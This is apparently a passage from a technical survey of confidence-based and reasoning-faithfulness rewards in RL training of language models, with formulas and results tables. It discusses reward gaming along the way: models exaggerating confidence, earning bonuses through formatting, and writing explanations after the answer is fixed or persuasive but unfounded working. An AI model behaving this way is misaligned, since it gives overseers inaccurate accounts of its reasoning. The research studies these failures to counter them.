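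Transfer to new subjects is stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree improved mathematical accuracy even with no mathematics in the training data. RLPR, also using training data without mathematics, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 78.0%. Memorising the training answers can't explain these gains, but better formatting or sharpening might. Fan found that a much larger gain in a small Qwen model came mostly from the model no longer repeating the question. The benchmark answers may also have been in the models' earlier training data.

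The main results from all five teams are accuracies or likelihoods, not grades of whether the reasoning is sound. VeriFree's equality with the outcome reward suggests that, at the same accuracy, a VeriFree model and one trained with a reliable checker should produce about the same share of lucky answers. Graders could test this by comparing the two models.

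## Training experiments that weigh correct answers by confidence

A plain outcome reward gives every correct answer the same credit. Several teams still check whether the model's answer is right, but then raise or lower the reward according to the model's confidence.

### Why low confidence might expose a guess

In *CONFCLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the idea from exams. They argue that a student who answers correctly without much confidence probably guessed, so the working behind the answer deserves less credit. A student who is sure of a wrong answer has seriously misunderstood something and should lose the most marks.

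He, Ren and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about small models in *Beyond Correctness*. On hard questions, a small model often lacks the knowledge to answer confidently. It tries poor or inconsistent reasoning and occasionally reaches the right answer, which a rule-based checker then rewards. The researchers want training to penalise such answers even though they are correct.

### Multiplying the reward by confidence

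Zhang and colleagues call their method ConfClip. They measure confidence over the whole response, as the geometric mean of the probabilities $\pi_t$ that the model gave to each of its $n$ tokens:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_t\right)^{1/n}$$

A correct response earns $+s$ and a wrong one $-s$, where $s$ is the $n$th root of the product of the probabilities of the response's $n$ tokens. The score covers the whole response because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer by the time it writes it down, so the probability of the final answer alone is high whatever came before. Taking the $n$th root makes long and short responses comparable. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, but its $s$ is 0.9.

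The measure therefore reflects both how sure the model is of its answer and how predictable the wording is, so a vague response made of stock phrases can score higher than an unusual but sound derivation.

Using this reward directly made training collapse. On difficult questions, most responses are wrong, and a hesitant wrong response is penalized less than a confident one. The hesitant response can then score above the group's average, and training makes it more likely. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues limit confidence to the range from 0.8 to 1. The example below uses invented figures for eight responses to one question and omits the division by $\sigma$.

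| Response | Number | Confidence | Advantage without limit | Advantage with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, hesitant | 1 | 0.3 | +0.825 | +1.45 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 3 | 0.3 | +0.225 | −0.15 |
| Wrong, confident | 4 | 0.9 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

Without the limit, the three hesitant wrong responses all have a positive advantage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit in an experiment, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps, with confidence several orders of magnitude lower than normal.

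The limit also weakens the original idea, since a correct guess with confidence 0.3 now gets a reward of 0.8. GRPO weakens it further on questions where only one of eight responses is right, which is where lucky guesses have their largest effect. If the seven wrong responses are equally confident, the rewards take only two values, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the correct response its usual advantage of +2.65, however low its confidence.

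Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and those for the AIME are averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and reward | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 63.1 | 78.4 | 1.8 | 39.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, ConfClip | 64.3 | 79.2 | 5.2 | 39.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 71.5 | 82.3 | 6.3 | 50.3 |
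| 7 billion parameters, ConfClip | 72.4 | 85.2 | 6.5 | 50.2 |

Most of the gains were around one point. Late in training, ConfClip's responses were also shorter than GRPO's. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and length but didn't grade the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether ConfClip reduced the share of lucky answers.

### A small bonus for confidence

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ConSteer-RL*, keep a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and add a smaller term for confidence. With their default settings, the reward is

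$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.15\,c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -(1 + 0.15\,c) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Their confidence $c$ is ConfClip's $s$ raised to the power $1/T$. They introduced $T$ because more than 70% of responses from two Qwen3 models had a confidence above 0.9, so there was little difference to reward. Setting $T$ to 0.5 squares the values, which spreads them out.

The team reports average gains over GRPO of 4.0, 2.6 and 2.3 points on seven mathematics benchmarks. These gains depend heavily on $T$:

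| Model | GRPO | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.2 | 37.5 | **40.2** | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4 | 43.1 | 43.2 | **45.0** |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 45.3 | 45.1 | **48.7** |

The headline figures use whichever setting scored best for each model on the same benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the other two settings did worse than GRPO. The largest headline gain, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, includes results from three AIME contests of only 30 problems each, where its scores rose by the equivalent of one, one and two problems.

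Miao and colleagues also tried measuring confidence only on the tokens of the final answer. Confidence then clustered near 1, and the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell to 36.2%, the same as with GRPO. They explain that models assign high confidence to standard formatting near the end of a response, so a model can earn the bonus through formatting without reasoning any better. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to score the whole response.

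Apart from accuracy, the evidence about reasoning comes from selected cases. In one, the GRPO model got stuck in a loop of 289 steps beginning with "Wait", while the ConSteer-RL model factorised the expression and found the answer. These cases illustrate a possible benefit but can't show how often it occurs.

### A reward model that rejects hesitant answers

He and colleagues used a trained judge instead of a formula. They built its training data as follows:

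1. Three language models each answered every question five times.
2. The team marked each response right or wrong. It also marked the response "certain" if its answer came up in at least half of a set of repeated samples, and "uncertain" otherwise.
3. The team paired responses to the same question. The preferred response was always both right and certain. The rejected one was wrong, uncertain or both.
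4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from about 20,000 such pairs to score preferred responses higher.

This labelling depends on how often a model gives an answer, not on the working in a particular response. In the remainder example, A came up in three of eight samples, so the sound derivation and the guess would both count as uncertain.

All of a model's correct responses to a question get the same label, which depends on whether the model gives the correct answer in at least half of its samples. Two correct responses with different labels must therefore come from different models, so the judge could learn to recognise the stronger model's writing. He and colleagues didn't test for this, but they suggest that a version trained only on confidence learned wording patterns linked to uncertainty.

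They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the judge's score as its reward. For comparison, they used a rule-based checker and judges trained on correctness or confidence alone. FOLIO tests logic, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Reward | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | FOLIO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28.8 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 68.0 | 49.9 |
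| Judge, correctness only | 29.8 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| Judge, confidence only | 32.3 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 47.8 |
| Judge, both | 35.4 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 |

The judge that combined correctness and confidence had the best average, mainly because of its results on GPQA Diamond and FOLIO. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the combined judge's lead over the rule-based checker there is 13 questions. On mathematics, the combined judge did worst of the four.

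Responses also averaged 245 tokens with the combined judge, up from 208 with the rule-based checker. He and colleagues take this as a sign of more complete reasoning, but a longer response isn't necessarily sounder. Like ConfClip, this experiment measured accuracy and length rather than the quality of the reasoning.

### The incentive to claim full confidence

Rewards that multiply correctness by confidence give a model a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the response earns its confidence $c$ if it is right and loses $c$ if it is wrong. The expected reward is

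$$pc - (1-p)c = c(2p - 1)$$

If $p$ is above one half, the expected reward rises with $c$, so the best confidence is 1. If $p$ is below one half, the best confidence is 0. An answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance both earn the highest expected reward at full confidence, so confidence no longer distinguishes them.

ConSteer-RL's formula has the same property, since its expected reward is $(2p-1)(1+0.15c)$. Leaving out the penalty for errors makes the problem worse, because the expected reward is then $pc$ and even a blind guess among four options earns the most at full confidence.

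This calculation assumes that the model can change $c$ without changing $p$. In ConfClip and ConSteer-RL, it would have to do so by making its tokens more predictable, which is a form of sharpening. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with ConfClip ended training about as confident as one trained without it, so the incentive had little visible effect there. They had also limited the reward for confidence to a narrow range.

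### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove the incentive to exaggerate by adding a Brier penalty. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a stated confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

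$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the best stated confidence is the true probability of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

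The table compares the two incentives for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence | Expected reward, $c(2p-1)$ | Expected reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | **0.36** |
| 1.0 | **0.20** | 0.20 |

The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that a logarithmic penalty couldn't replace the Brier penalty, because it has no upper limit. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, compared with 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence.

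### What RLCR achieved inside and outside its training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 math problems.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, and zero means perfect calibration. The classifier in the table is a second model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

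| Training data and method | Accuracy inside domain | Calibration error inside | Accuracy outside domain | Calibration error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
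| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy inside the training domain and was much better calibrated. Outside that domain, RLVR made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR improved it. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Isha Puri, who co-led the work, says ordinary reinforcement learning makes models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

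An error of 0.21 is still large, because it means that confidence differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidence scores added up to more than 1.

Even blind guesses can be well calibrated, so Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69 inside the domain and 0.68 outside it, while RLVR scored 0.50 both times. RLCR's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it would still rank about one pair in three incorrectly.

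Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when the team told it to skip the analysis.

Later experiments were less favourable. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found that a heavier Brier penalty traded accuracy for calibration and didn't consistently improve both. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought. On MATH-500, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.065, against 0.203 for GRPO, but on AIME 2024 RLCR was more overconfident, at 0.243 against 0.108. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the team measured GRPO's confidence with a separately trained probe and took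 RLCR's from the figure the model wrote.

The confidence figures that models state may be part of the problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that these figures cluster around a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after RLCR training. Its method, CREDO, instead measures confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens.

None of these results measures the quality of the reasoning. RLCR makes a guess easier to recognise if the model reports low confidence in it, but the theorem is about the probability that an answer is correct. It applies equally whether the model reached the answer by recall, a false rule or sound reasoning.

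### Why confidence can favour recall over reasoning

Low confidence doesn't always indicate a guess. Suppose a model gives three correct responses to the same question. It recalls the answer in one response, with confidence 0.99, derives it with difficulty in another, finishing with confidence 0.6, and guesses in the third, with confidence 0.3. The table shows the reward each method would give each response if they all measured these confidence values.

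| Reward | Recalled | Derived with difficulty | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence as a weight | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| ConfClip, with its limit | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ConSteer-RL | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| RLCR | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Every reward that depends on confidence is highest for the recalled answer. Simple weighting does give the guess the lowest reward, but it can also count against the derivation. If these three responses made up the whole group, the average reward would be 0.63, so the derivation would have an advantage of −0.03 and the recalled answer +0.36. A plain outcome reward would give all three an advantage of zero, so adding confidence here turns a neutral update into one that favours recall.

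The effect would be smaller if the model recalled answers to very few training questions. But correct answers that took difficult derivations would still get less weight, even though the model might learn most from them. A model is often unsure after a long calculation, even when it made no mistake, because it could have made one at any of several steps.

CREDO instead gives more weight to a response the further its outcome is from the model's confidence, on the grounds that an unexpected success or a confident mistake is more informative. If the weight equals that difference, the recalled answer gets 0.01, the derivation 0.40 and the guess 0.70, so the guess is rewarded most. No reward that only rises or only falls with confidence can rank the derivation first, because its confidence lies between the other two.

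### Tying confidence to the working

One reply to this objection is to reward confidence only when the working supports it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, have a language model score each chain of thought on whether it is coherent, uses relevant evidence and leads to the chosen answer. The judge doesn't see the reference answer. If $Q$ is its score, $C$ is the model's confidence in the option it chose, and $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

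$$R = A(1 + \lambda T) - \gamma(1-A)C - \beta\max(C - Q,\, 0)$$

The alignment score $T$ is high when $Q$ and $C$ are both high, and falls as the gap between them grows. The second term penalises confident errors, and the third penalises confidence greater than the working supports, even when the answer is right.

The next table applies this reward to the three responses and adds a recalled answer with polished working. The judge's scores and the weights are invented, with $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ all set to 1. $T$ is the average of $Q$ and $C$, minus $C - Q$ if $C$ is larger or half of $Q - C$ if $Q$ is larger, with a minimum of zero.

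| Correct response | Confidence $C$ | Support $Q$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled, vague working | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Derived with difficulty | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Guessed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Recalled, polished working | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.89 |

The derivation now ranks above both the guess and the recalled answer with vague working. But if the model has also memorised a solution, or can write a convincing one to fit the answer it recalls, the recalled answer ranks first again.

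CoRA is the only one of the four confidence-weighted methods whose developers systematically measured reasoning quality. They trained three models on 200 questions from each of three multiple-choice datasets, then tested them on 500 others. A separate model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the reasoning. Each cell shows the change in accuracy compared with GRPO, then the change in support, both in percentage points.

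| Dataset | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | +0.4 / +1.1 | −0.8 / +3.8 | +1.6 / +6.1 |
| MedQA | −2.2 / −0.7 | −2.4 / +5.1 | +1.0 / +11.8 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.0 / +0.2 | +3.4 / +3.8 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

Support improved in eight of nine cases, and the gap between confidence and support shrank in all nine. Changes in accuracy were mixed, and accuracy fell for two of the three models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A two-point change is only ten questions, so most of these accuracy differences could be due to chance.

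CoRA training raised support most for Gemma on MedQA, where its working reached an average support score of 94% but only 56% of its answers were right. Gemma's confidence closely matched the judge's score but was far above its accuracy. Working can support a wrong answer if it starts from a false medical claim, and a judge without the reference answer may miss the error. Training could therefore have taught Gemma to write more persuasive explanations. Xiong and colleagues note that a supportive explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

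### Measuring confidence inside the working

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, measure confidence from individual steps, without a judge. For each number in the working that doesn't appear in the question, and which the model presumably calculated, they compute the entropy $H$, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. They set confidence to $e^{-H_{\max}}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the highest of these entropies. The reward for a right answer rises with this confidence, and so does the penalty for a wrong one.

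The response's confidence is therefore the confidence of its least certain calculation. Suppose the model is sure of nine calculated numbers but splits its probability evenly between two values for the tenth. The entropy at the tenth number is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives the response a confidence of 0.5. Averaging the entropy over all ten numbers would instead give 0.93, so the uncertain number would barely lower the score.

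Wang and Zhang first taught four models to plan solutions without numbers, then compared these choices. The figures are average accuracies on six sets of word problems.

| Confidence in the reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.95 | 82.31 | 83.85 | 83.63 |
| Average over steps | 75.43 | 81.95 | 83.35 | 83.88 |
| Most certain step | 75.47 | 81.98 | 83.67 | 83.97 |
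| Least certain step | 77.33 | 84.50 | 84.72 | 84.50 |

Rewarding confidence at the least certain step improved every model, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Rewarding the other two confidence measures did slightly worse than using no confidence reward in three of the four models. This suggests that where a method measures confidence can matter more than whether it uses confidence at all. However, most of Qwen2.5's gain came from one benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.9%.

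This method would lower the reward for a derivation with one step the model is unsure of, but not for an answer recalled without working, because that response may contain only one new number, the answer itself, and the model would be sure of it. Wang and Zhang measured accuracy and confidence but didn't check whether the steps were sound.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues track confidence through the response instead. They cut the reasoning at several points, have the model answer repeatedly from each one, and train a small probe to predict how often those answers are correct. The reward for confidence is the probe's average prediction at points where the model usually succeeds, minus its average at points where the model usually fails. A derivation with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.6. If the model recalls the answer from the start, there are no failing points and the team counts their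 average as zero, so the reward is about 0.99. Like the simpler rewards, this one can be higher for recall than for reasoning.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure is trained to match the share of correct answers in a group of its responses, and the second to match whether the particular response is right. On the mathematics test BigMathDigits, the 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error 52.5% lower than the best method with a single confidence figure, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

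As in the remainder example, the change between the two figures could help distinguish recalled answers from derived ones. Finlay and colleagues use this change to analyse responses but don't reward it. The change would also be small for any question the model reliably solves by reasoning, because the first figure predicts success however the model reaches the answer.

### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

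All these methods assume that confidence contains information about correctness. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. Ten small models, each with a linear probe on its internal activations, were trained to predict the probability they would assign to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They made the prediction before answering and wrote no chain of thought.

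Training helped considerably. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on test questions was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models had stated before training. Yax and colleagues then asked whether the new confidence followed accuracy or something else that often goes with it. They measured consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always chooses the same option. Suppose that a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

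The answer depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The table shows correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The arithmetic test was similar to its training questions, while the medical test covered different subjects from those in training.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

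On the medical questions, the model's confidence was far too high when it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below the 25% expected from random choice, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. The same pattern held across the ten models. In those trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but when Yax and colleagues asked them about science or medicine, it tracked how consistently they chose the same answer.

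Yax and colleagues suggest that during training a model learns how well it does on particular topics, and that this knowledge doesn't carry over to other topics. Consistency depends only on the model's own answers, so it is available for any question, and it also appeared earlier in training. A firmly held false belief produces the same signal as a true one, so a model may have no internal way to detect its most consistent errors.

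If confidence mostly measures consistency, this is more of a problem for a confidence-weighted reward when answers are correct than when they are wrong. During training, the answer key exposes wrong answers, so the penalty still applies. But low confidence in a correct answer means only that the model rarely gives that answer, which is true of a lucky guess and also of a sound derivation that the model seldom completes. After training there is no answer key, and a model that consistently applies a false exponent rule would report high confidence in its wrong answers too.

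Unlike RLCR, the experiment used models that answered factual questions directly and a probe that learned from known accuracies rather than through reinforcement learning. A model that works through a problem before stating its confidence may notice errors that these models could not. RLCR's weaker calibration outside its training domain fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, but Damani and colleagues didn't test whether its confidence there followed accuracy or consistency.

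## Tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model can choose its answer before writing anything and still give sound reasoning and a confident answer. Grading can't detect this, because a grader sees only the text. Several teams have therefore cut the reasoning short, edited it, or planted a hint in the question, then checked whether the answer changed.

### Cutting the reasoning short

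In the truncation test, researchers cut off a chain of thought at several points and make the model answer immediately, usually several times at each point. The share of these answers that match the model's final answer at each point shows how its confidence changes as it reasons. Gai and colleagues use this test to detect premature confidence.

The invented curves below are for two responses to the remainder question. Both end in A.

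| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived answer | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Recalled answer | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If the derivation is stopped 40% of the way through, the model fails to reach the answer more than half the time. Stopping the recalled response makes almost no difference, so its written working can have done little to determine the answer.

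Gai and colleagues classify a response by the rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain. They call its confidence premature if the correlation is below a threshold, usually 0.4. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so the recalled answer above would score a perfect 1. They got similar groupings with a measure that accounts for the size of the rise, with at least 87% agreement at the usual threshold.

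### When models settle on an answer

*Concise-9B* (2026) applies the test to long chains of thought, with a reading every 2,048 tokens. It counts an answer as fixed at the first reading after which it no longer changes. On two sets of problems, the answer was fixed before the end in 88% of chains on one and 83% on the other, and in half of all chains it was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking. Wrong answers were often fixed early too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly tracks when the answer changes during reasoning and treats much of the text after the last change as explanation.

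That later text may still be useful. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but the model can't predict which checks will find one.

The timing also depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), forced answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning. On the harder GPQA Diamond, accuracy started much lower and improved gradually. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut short the reasoning of two small Qwen models on school word problems. The correct answer was rarely available after the first step and emerged over the later ones.

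Instead of forcing an answer, some researchers train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe identified a 7-billion-parameter model's final option 29% of the time a quarter of the way through its reasoning, barely better than the 27% from always naming the most common letter. But just before the model mentioned an option it later rejected, the probe predicted that option 79% of the time. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to write, even if the model hasn't decided on that answer.

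### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used truncation to study what RLVR does to the role of the reasoning. (This isn't the team behind RLPR, whose first author is also called Yu.) Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The causal importance of reasoning is

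$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal and never exceeds 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Its average over the six points in the table above is 0.23 for the derived answer and less than 0.01 for the recalled one.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the chain of reasoning contains enough to reach the answer. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the chain. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the remaining text to reach an answer, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

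Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, most of them puzzles and text or grid manipulations. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one extreme case, a Llama model learning futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

The team then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version scored about 5 points higher on average than the version that reasoned, but on the remaining tasks it scored 18 points lower. Low scores on the two measures thus identified reasoning that contributed little to accuracy.

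Both measures rose reliably only when RLVR had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When the gain was smaller, sufficiency usually fell. A model that improves a little may have learned a shortcut it can apply without writing out any reasoning.

### Getting the model to use its working

Direct answering did as well on those tasks, but that doesn't mean reasoning was no use for them. The model may simply not have known how to reason about them. To test this, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before RLVR, they trained the model to imitate a few chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. These are the approximate results after RLVR:

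| Example chains | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off near 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Written reasoning could help on these tasks, but an outcome reward alone had not taught the model to use it.

The team also tried adding either measure to the outcome reward, without example chains. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. The model wrote more concrete steps and calculations. It could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team removed paraphrases of the question and measured again. Most of the conclusion held, including the improvement in sufficiency. These rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the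 model started with almost no correct answers. *CRoS* (2026) similarly adds a reward for how strongly the answer depends on the chain of thought.

### Does early commitment go with flawed reasoning?

A model can commit to an answer early and still explain it soundly, so Gai and colleagues checked how often this happens. They collected responses from two 32-billion-parameter models and used OpenAI's o3-mini to split each reasoning chain into single statements and check each one against the question and the earlier statements. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, chains in which the model became confident prematurely had 2.8 times as many flaws as those in which its confidence grew gradually.

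Wrong answers alone could produce such a gap, so the team repeated the comparison on only the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct responses with at least one flaw at different rank correlation thresholds.

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, premature | 10.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| CSQA, gradual | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPQA, premature | 71.4 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 64.7 |
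| GPQA, gradual | 56.8 | 61.0 | 55.9 | 57.1 |

Gai and colleagues highlight the widest gap on CSQA, 12.5% against 3.7%. The difference has the same direction at every threshold on both tests, but it is sometimes small. The pattern is weaker still on a set of long mystery and planning puzzles, where the order of the two groups flips at some thresholds.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One question asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder doesn't prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". This could easily happen if the model's choice was fixed before it wrote the reasoning, because the reasoning would then have no effect on the answer.

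### A reward for confidence that rises gradually

Gai and colleagues turned this correlation into a training method, progressive confidence shaping. The rewards for final confidence in the previous section depend on where the curve ends, while this one depends on its shape. During training, the confidence $c_k$ at each cut is the share of forced answers that match the reference answer. The method multiplies six such values by fixed weights, adds them up, and subtracts the result from the response's GRPO advantage:

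$$\tilde A = A - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength. For the derived answer in the opening table, the sum is

$$0.125 + 0.09 + 0.045 - 0.07 - 0.27 - 0.49 = -0.57$$

For the recalled answer it is

$$0.465 + 0.282 + 0.095 - 0.096 - 0.291 - 0.49 = -0.035$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the derivation's advantage rises by 0.285 and the recalled answer's by only 0.018. The weights add up to zero, so a flat curve leaves the advantage unchanged, whether the model is certain or uncertain throughout. Early commitment therefore mostly means missing a bonus, and only a falling curve is penalized.

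The adjustment also applies to wrong responses. A model that reaches the right answer late in its reasoning and then abandons it gets some credit for the progress.

The table compares accuracy after plain GRPO and after shaping. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by computing (467 + 524) − 55.

| Test | Model | GRPO | With shaping |
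|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |

The hard Countdown result stands out, but its size is uncertain because the paper's appendix reports a plain GRPO baseline of about 30% instead of 19.1%. The baseline also solved only 24.0% of problems when given 128 attempts at each, compared with 81.2% with shaping, so it had largely stopped producing varied answers. Part of the gain from shaping may come from preventing this loss of variety.

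Shaping rewards both partial progress in wrong responses and gradual confidence in correct ones. To separate the two effects, the team applied shaping only to correct responses. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points over plain GRPO, more than half of the full method's gain.

Unlike most experiments on confidence rewards, this one also graded the reasoning. The share of correct responses with a flaw in their reasoning fell from 23.5% to 9.2% on hard Countdown, and from 58.3% to 43.4% on the science questions for the smallest model. These comparisons exclude wrong answers, so higher accuracy alone can't explain the declines, but they rely on o3-mini as the judge.

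### When training favours early commitment

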